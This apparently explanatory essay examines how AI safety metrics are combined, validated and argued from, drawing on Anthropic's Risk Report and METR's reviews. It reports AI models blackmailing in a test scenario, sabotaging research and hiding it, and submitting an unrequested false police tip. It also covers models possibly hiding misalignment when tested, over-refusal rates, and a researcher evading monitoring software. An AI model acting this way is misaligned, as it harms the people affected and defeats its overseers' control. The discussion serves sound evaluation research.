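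Zhang and Hardt added noise to seven benchmarks that average scores, and could reorder the models more when model rankings differed more from task to task. The correlation was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measured reordering. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they added models instead of noise and found correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. In over half of these eleven benchmarks, they could move at least one leading model by half the length of the ranking or more. They searched for the most disruptive changes, so a typical change would have a smaller effect. They also included artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which probably strengthened the correlations.

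When all the tasks in a benchmark rank models in the same order, the overall ranking is stable because the tasks in effect repeat one another. Safety metrics often rank models differently, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A ranking that combines a broad set of safety metrics will therefore probably depend on how they are weighted or which models are included, so its publisher should also release the separate scores.

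#### Later work on ranking rules

If testers compare models in pairs by which one wins on more tasks, they may not get an overall ranking. In the nine-task example, X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in HELM's results on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, counting wins across metrics such as accuracy and response time instead of tasks. They found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, they could reverse the order of two models in a ranking based on average position by adding a third model. The 23 models form 1,771 possible trios, so one cycle in a subject doesn't make the whole ranking incoherent.

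*Beyond Arrow* also gives conditions under which majority voting produces a consistent ranking. One is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side. Safety scores could meet this condition if models ran from permissive to strict. Strict models would score highest on a test of harmful requests, permissive models on a test of harmless requests, and models in between on a test of ambiguous requests. In the HELM data, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics met the condition in every subject. Testers can therefore check whether their metrics allow a consistent ranking before they publish one.

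Mean win rate is harder to game than a plain average. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to reach the top of a leaderboard. On HELM's MMLU results, the median was 78% of subjects under mean win rate and 28% under a plain average. Huge gains on a few tasks can make up for many mediocre results in an average, but mean win rate gives a model no extra credit on a task once it beats every rival. The calculation assumes that training on one task doesn't improve results on the others, which is unlikely for related subjects. A publisher worried about gaming may prefer mean win rate, even though new entrants can change the order of existing models.

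### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. The hallucination tests include an example of two metrics that readers have to consider together.

OpenAI (2025) asked the models factual questions without web search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely made false statements about real people, but they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 declined far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about people, but also more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for all three models.

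Invented figures with equal ratios show what each metric would suggest.

| Out of 100 questions | Cautious model | Eager model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined | 70 | 10 |
| Correct | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong | 15 | 45 |

The cautious model gives a third as many wrong answers as the eager one, but also a third as many correct answers, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite order. Both models are right half the time when they answer. The cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, and the eager model is better if it does less. A nurse checking a dose could reasonably choose the cautious model, and a student looking for leads to follow up could reasonably choose the eager one. All the models did very well on such questions when they had web search, so the difference may matter little in products that include it.

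In Anthropic's half of the exchange, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also paired two metrics, scoring cooperation with misuse and needless refusal in the same simulated conversations. Sonnet 4 and o3 were similarly cautious about misuse, but o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. Sonnet 4 therefore comes close to a Pareto win on these two metrics. It no longer does when sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) is included, because o3 was the only model that didn't struggle with it.

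OpenAI also ran 13 tests of scheming 100 times each, checking for behavior such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or falsely claiming to have finished a task. It averaged the 13 rates but warned that outliers could dominate the result. A model that schemed 65% of the time in one test and never in the others would average 5%, the same as a model that schemed 5% of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the tests in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%. The count of zeros would distinguish these two models, because the first would have 12 and the second none.

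Neither company was aiming for precise comparisons. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller models. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute values of their scores aren't meaningful. They also used a single judge, Claude Opus 4, to score misuse, needless refusal and sycophancy, so any bias in that judge could affect all three scores.

### Do the metrics confirm one another?

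The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, helps researchers tell whether metrics agree because they measure the same property or because they share a method. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

In this invented example, a language-model judge and a panel of experts each score the same AI models on refusing harmful requests and on truthfulness.

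| | Refusal, judge | Truthfulness, judge | Refusal, experts | Truthfulness, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Refusal, judge** | (0.89) | | | |
| **Truthfulness, judge** | 0.67 | (0.89) | | |
| **Refusal, experts** | 0.43 | 0.04 | (0.81) | |
| **Truthfulness, experts** | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.16 | (0.81) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations expected if the same method scored the same trait again. The two figures of 0.43 are correlations between different methods scoring the same trait. They are convergent evidence because the judge and the experts have little in common except the trait they score. They are also well above 0.04, the correlation when both trait and method differ, as they should be.

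The problem is that the judge's refusal scores correlate more strongly with its own truthfulness scores (0.67) than with the experts' refusal scores. The experts' two scores correlate at only 0.16, so the traits themselves are probably almost unrelated. The judge is probably rewarding something else, perhaps a polite or confident style, whichever trait it is scoring. If the company had seen only the 0.67, it might have concluded that refusal and truthfulness are closely related.

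The table follows from a simple model in which each score is the sum of the trait, the method's habits and noise, and the two traits correlate at 0.1. The trait accounts for 25% of the variation in the judge's scores, and the judge's habits account for 64%. For the experts, the shares are 72% and 9%. The judge is more reliable than the experts, but mainly because it repeats its habits.

OpenAI's half of the exchange includes a real error of this kind. On a jailbreak test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI staff read the responses and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a response as a failure when a model declined tactfully instead of refusing bluntly. If testers had used that grader on five more jailbreak tests, the Claude models might have scored lower on all of them, and the agreement among the tests would have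 looked like strong evidence.

### Why more metrics may add little

People often expect an average of several metrics to be more precise than any one of them. This works to the extent that the errors are independent and cancel out. If m metrics are equally noisy and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average is as precise as an average of

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent metrics. This is the formula that applied to groups of paraphrased prompts. For eight metrics with r = 0.7, the result is 8/5.9, or about 1.4. If each metric has a typical error of 4 points, the average of eight has a typical error of 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 if the errors were independent. Adding more metrics of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.43 here.

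Varying the method would help more. Suppose one judge scores four of the metrics and an unrelated judge scores the other four, and that errors correlate at 0.7 within each judge's metrics and not at all between judges. The eight metrics are then worth about 2.6 independent ones. Even two metrics, one from each judge, would be worth 2, which is more than eight from a single judge.

The r in this formula is the correlation between the metrics' errors, not between their scores. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are strongly correlated, but possibly because both accurately reflect how strict each model is. Testers can estimate r by comparing each metric with careful human grading of a sample and checking whether the metrics tend to be wrong about the same models.

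The formula also accounts only for noise. A new metric may be worth adding because it covers a harm the others omit, even if it doesn't make the average more precise.

### False alarms from many tests

A company that compares a new model with its predecessor on many metrics should expect some differences by chance. Suppose it uses 20 independent metrics, counts a difference as significant at the usual 5% level, and the two models are equally safe. The chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, half of these differences will favour the new model, so the company could advertise at least one "significant improvement" about 40% of the time. If the errors are positively correlated, the chance of any false alarm is usually lower, but false alarms tend to occur together.

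The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real differences. For example, four metrics might have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, where a p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally safe.

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. It is below, so the difference counts.
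2. Compare the next with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It is also below.
3. Compare the third with 0.05/2 = 0.025. It is above, so stop, and treat it and the remaining one as possible chance results.

Holm's method therefore finds two differences. Bonferroni would find one, and with no correction there would be three.

These corrections suit a developer who wants to claim an improvement, but they can be dangerous for a company checking whether a model has become less safe. A stricter threshold misses more real declines, and missing a decline may be far worse than investigating a false alarm. The company could instead keep the 5% level and use new requests to retest every metric that triggers an alarm. With 20 independent metrics and no real change, the chance that any metric triggers an alarm twice is about 5%. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting a real decline, both tests will detect it 81% of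 the time. For the most serious risks, the company may prefer to investigate after a single alarm.

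## What must be shown before a broad safety claim is accepted?

A retest can show that a model's lower failure rate wasn't luck. Deciding whether that rate justifies releasing the model still requires an argument.

Suppose a developer claims that model X is safer than model W, and cites as evidence that the attack success rate fell from 12% for W to 4% for X. The developer is assuming, without saying so, that a model does less harm if fewer of these attacks succeed against it. The developer also leaves out the conditions that would defeat the argument even if both rates were correct, such as X having been trained on the attacks in the test. Even if the argument held, some things would remain unknown, such as how X behaves when it has access to a customer's files.

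Under Kane's approach to validity, test developers should write all of this down. They need more evidence the further the claim goes beyond the test.

### Which evidence does a claim need?

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or about a construct. If it is about a criterion, they ask whether the testers measured that criterion or a different one. If the testers measured a different one, the next question is whether the score predicts the claimed criterion directly or only through some underlying ability. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

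| What the claim is about | Example of a claim from a GPQA score | Evidence that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The criterion that the testers measured | The model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. | Content; also external, if the claim covers other settings |
| A different criterion | The model can answer scientific questions in general. | Content, external and criterion |
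| A criterion that depends on a related ability | The model can diagnose patients. | The same, or else construct evidence that scientific and medical reasoning go together |
| A construct | The model can reason. | All kinds, above all construct |

Criterion evidence shows that a score predicts another outcome, so the score can be used for that prediction without settling what it measures. For example, if scores in a mathematics olympiad reliably predict scores on a textbook's algebra questions, a tester can use the first to forecast the second. If attack success rates reliably predicted confirmed misuse from one release to the next, a company could likewise use them to forecast misuse without a theory of safety. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether they do, so a safety claim usually depends on the harder task of showing that the metric measures safety itself, the construct.

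To support a broad safety claim, evaluators need what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to what people can observe. A network for AI safety would specify whether a model that resists jailbreaks also tends to be honest with users and careful with their files. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation has no explicit network of this kind. The factor analyses of safety benchmarks are a start, but they cover few benchmarks and mostly concern refusals.

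Salaudeen and colleagues also consider the consequences of how people interpret a score. An employer who reads a high GPQA score as proof of general reasoning might replace staff with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions.

Their scheme helps an evaluator find missing evidence, but it doesn't set a pass mark. They grade the support for each claim as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and call these grades subjective. "Reasonable" means only that someone has dealt with the obvious threats to validity, and two evaluators could easily disagree about that.

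### What a fall from 12% to 4% supports

Suppose the test of X and W consisted of 500 requests for help with fraud, each disguised with a published jailbreak. The testers sent every request once, in English, to both models without any outside filter. One judge graded all the responses and counted 60 successful attacks on W and 20 on X.

The narrowest supported claim is that this judge counted 60 successes against W and 20 against X on these 500 disguised fraud requests, each sent once in English without an outside filter. This is not yet a claim that X is safer than W. The table lists broader claims in order, with the extra evidence each one needs.

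| Claim | Further evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X really gave help with fewer of these requests. | Human labels for a sample of responses from each model | The judge misses failures written in X's style. |
| X resists disguised fraud requests better than W. | New requests, sampled from a stated population | X's developer trained it on the published jailbreaks. |
| X also resists requests for other kinds of harm better. | Separate results for each harm | X does better on fraud and worse on weapons. |
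| The advantage holds under other conditions. | Repeated attempts, long conversations, other languages, tools, attackers who adapt | W does better when attackers can try again. |
| X causes less harm in real use. | Incident rates among comparable users, with severity | X behaves better when it recognises a test. |
| X is safer overall. | Results on over-refusal and on harms that involve no attacker, with stated weights | X has a serious fault that nobody tested for. |

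If the requests are a random sample, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 11 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. If the judge caught all of W's failures but only one in three of X's, the two models would have failed equally often. People could check this fairly easily by labelling a few hundred responses.

Repeated attempts could reverse the result. If W always fails on the same 12% of requests, while X has a 4% chance of failing each time it receives any request, attackers who try each request ten times would succeed on 12% of requests against W and 34% against X.

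Results for one kind of misbehaviour may also not apply to others. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional scenario. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models had scored zero on the original test. The company warned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results, and that the improvement didn't guarantee safety in other situations.

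A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used new simulations that included code sabotage and covering up fraud. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Gemini isn't an Anthropic model, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's improvement failed to carry over. The researchers also caution that 20 runs per model, in scenarios chosen to expose failures, can't support a general safety ranking.

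An attack success rate is least informative about harm that involves no attacker, so X could resist every jailbreak and still cause harm of this kind. During one of Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a web page about an unsolved murder, filled in the page's form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. Its task was to create and run examples of how to use web pages, and its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. According to Exame, the message ended up in spam.

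An evaluator doesn't always have to take the steps in order. Good incident data would directly support the claim about real use, whatever the test had shown. But a developer has to decide before release, when it can't have much of that data. Even the broadest claim in the table only compares X with W, and X could be safer than W but still unfit for a hospital.

### Should developers have to declare their assumptions?

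*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify each one. The paper focuses mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities, in which developers think of ways a model could cause serious harm, design simpler tasks as proxies for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't, the developers infer that it is safe to release.

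That inference depends on three assumptions about an existing model:

- The developers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task can't do the harmful one.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

The assumption that a model that fails a proxy task can't cause the same harm another way is stronger than it looks. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a computer by exploiting a software flaw, and it fails. If the model could get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password, its failure on the proxy task is weak evidence that it can't break in.

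To make forecasts about future models, developers must also assume that some warning sign will appear before the dangerous ability, and that the gap between them will be long enough for a test to fall inside it. Suppose a developer tests its model each time the training compute doubles. If the warning sign appears at 1.2 times the compute of the last test and the dangerous ability at 1.8 times, the next test will happen after the model has already gained the dangerous ability.

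Barnett and Thiergart are again more optimistic about justifying the assumptions for misuse by people than for AI systems that act on their own. They see no current way to justify all of them for an autonomous system, because it might find methods that no human tester would consider.

Under their proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and developers could withhold details that would help an attacker. Regulators could halt development if tests showed too high a chance of danger, or if a developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

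This rule, combined with their view of what developers can justify today, could stop much of the most advanced AI development. Someone who thinks autonomous AI could cause a catastrophe may think that is the right outcome. A developer will object that the rule requires evidence nobody knows how to produce. But both could still agree on disclosure, which would burden developers much less than halting. If X's developer had to write "we assume that attackers try only once", customers would know to ask about repeated attempts.

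### Safety cases and their weak links

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants and railways. The author divides the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test result, an inspection or a record of past use.

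A metric is a weak link in a safety case if the main claim depends on it and nothing else in the case would reveal an error in it. Suppose the main claim needs five supporting claims to be true, and each is independently 95% likely. The probability that all five are true is 77%. If one of the five rests on an unchecked attack success rate and is 50% likely, that probability drops to 41%, even though the other four are still 95% likely.

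Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this type. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic set out its reasoning about misalignment more formally than its reasoning about automated research or chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment rating of "low" rests on eight numbered claims, and no single score could establish them all. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

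One of the eight is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, none stated more strongly than "unlikely". Drawing the stronger conclusion is legitimate if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the chance of such misalignment was 20% beforehand and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they would count as one, and the chance would still be about 8%.

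Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument, could be such a reason. If models hide their misalignment during tests, this would affect both the assessment of the current model and the company's experience with earlier ones.

A safety case can also fail at a step that nobody thought to test. In one case, the false assumption was that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that they were not running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, an eleven-month gap disclosed in the August report.

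Testing the safeguards themselves can help. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But if the software had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That conclusion seems to depend on models having to plan in text that the monitors can read, and a safety case should state this assumption.

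### Who checks the argument?

Reviewers can agree with a risk rating without accepting that the developer's argument justifies it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of Anthropic's misalignment argument. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed after the company commented.

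METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, so they could no longer provide much reassurance, and the company kept its rating at "low" with less confidence than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

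KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outside reader of the public report couldn't have discovered this by checking its logic.

Most people can't check METR's conclusion either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research too. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it relies on the companies for access, and some critics doubt that it can act as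 a check on them. Its review is still better evidence than the company's word alone, although readers have to trust METR's judgement where the data are missing.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes some of these expectations. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risks, calls for evaluations that are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that faults in the method don't explain the result, and external validity means that the result can be used as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. Developers also have to explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For model X, one such condition would be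 the spread of a new jailbreak that the test didn't include.

### What benchmark developers say about their own tests

We might expect developers of safety benchmarks to know how people use them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers, four in industry and one in academia, whose benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Three members of the research team then coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes.

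The participants hoped that benchmarks would be used to measure progress, compare models and hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. Those in industry evaluated their own products with internal tests, deliberate attempts to break the system, user logs and feedback, rather than relying on published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

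Even clinicians disagreed about what counts as harm, so the developer of a mental-health benchmark held repeated training sessions and group discussions. Some participants thought such disagreement had to be resolved before the benchmark could be valid, while others thought it reflected real differences between communities that a benchmark should represent. If the experts who label responses for X and W disagree in this way, the 4% depends partly on which experts the testers asked.

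Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He thinks a prompt loses its value once he shares it, because developers will soon train on it, so he estimates an expiry date for each dataset. The others had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to. They lacked the time, money or new data, and without feedback they had little reason to try.

Interviews with five people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media, can't show how common any of this is, and the interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks is better evidence about the tests, but the interviews help explain why faults persist after publication. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect feedback on how people use benchmarks, and that academia and industry agree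 on when to update or retire one.

### Is full validation too slow?

METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. A developer that waited this long before each release could fall behind its rivals, and its customers would go without improvements in the meantime, including safety improvements. If X is safer than W, delaying X leaves W's users with the less safe model for longer.

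Salaudeen and colleagues accept that no checklist can establish validity permanently, and they propose requiring more evidence when the possible harm is greater. For example, a claim that a model can reason well enough to solve puzzles in a game needs little support, but a claim that it can reason well enough to decide which patients to treat first needs strict conditions and independent replication.

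A simple calculation shows how quickly the standard rises. Let L be the loss from accepting a false safety claim, D the loss from rejecting a true one, and p the probability that the claim is true. Accepting the claim has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and rejecting it has an expected loss of pD. Accepting is therefore better when

p > L / (L + D).

The company needs to be more than 50% confident that the claim is true if a false claim and a needless delay would do equal damage, and more than 99% confident if a false claim would do 99 times as much damage.

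A company choosing L and D for itself has a conflict of interest, since it bears much of the loss from delay while other people suffer much of the harm. Salaudeen and colleagues propose that all stakeholders state in advance how much risk they will accept. Developers, subject experts and outside auditors would then review the evidence together and publish their decision and reasons. They could accept the claim, accept it despite known gaps, with safeguards and a date for re-evaluation, or ask for more evidence.

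A company can also define the harms, choose the weights and measure a test's detection power on older models before a new model exists, though it should check that the detection power holds for the new one. Human labels have to wait for the new model's responses, because a judge may make different errors on each model.

Scaling the evidence doesn't solve the problem for the most severe risks, because the tests provide the least confidence where the company needs it most. A few hundred more labels won't raise its confidence from 90% to 99.9% if it doesn't know whether the model recognises tests. The company can still reduce L by making a smaller decision. X's developer could replace W with X for existing customers, without new tools or permissions, once it had checked that X was no worse on other serious harms. Giving X control of a hospital's records would be a separate decision, and the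 fall from 12% to 4% would be very weak evidence for it.
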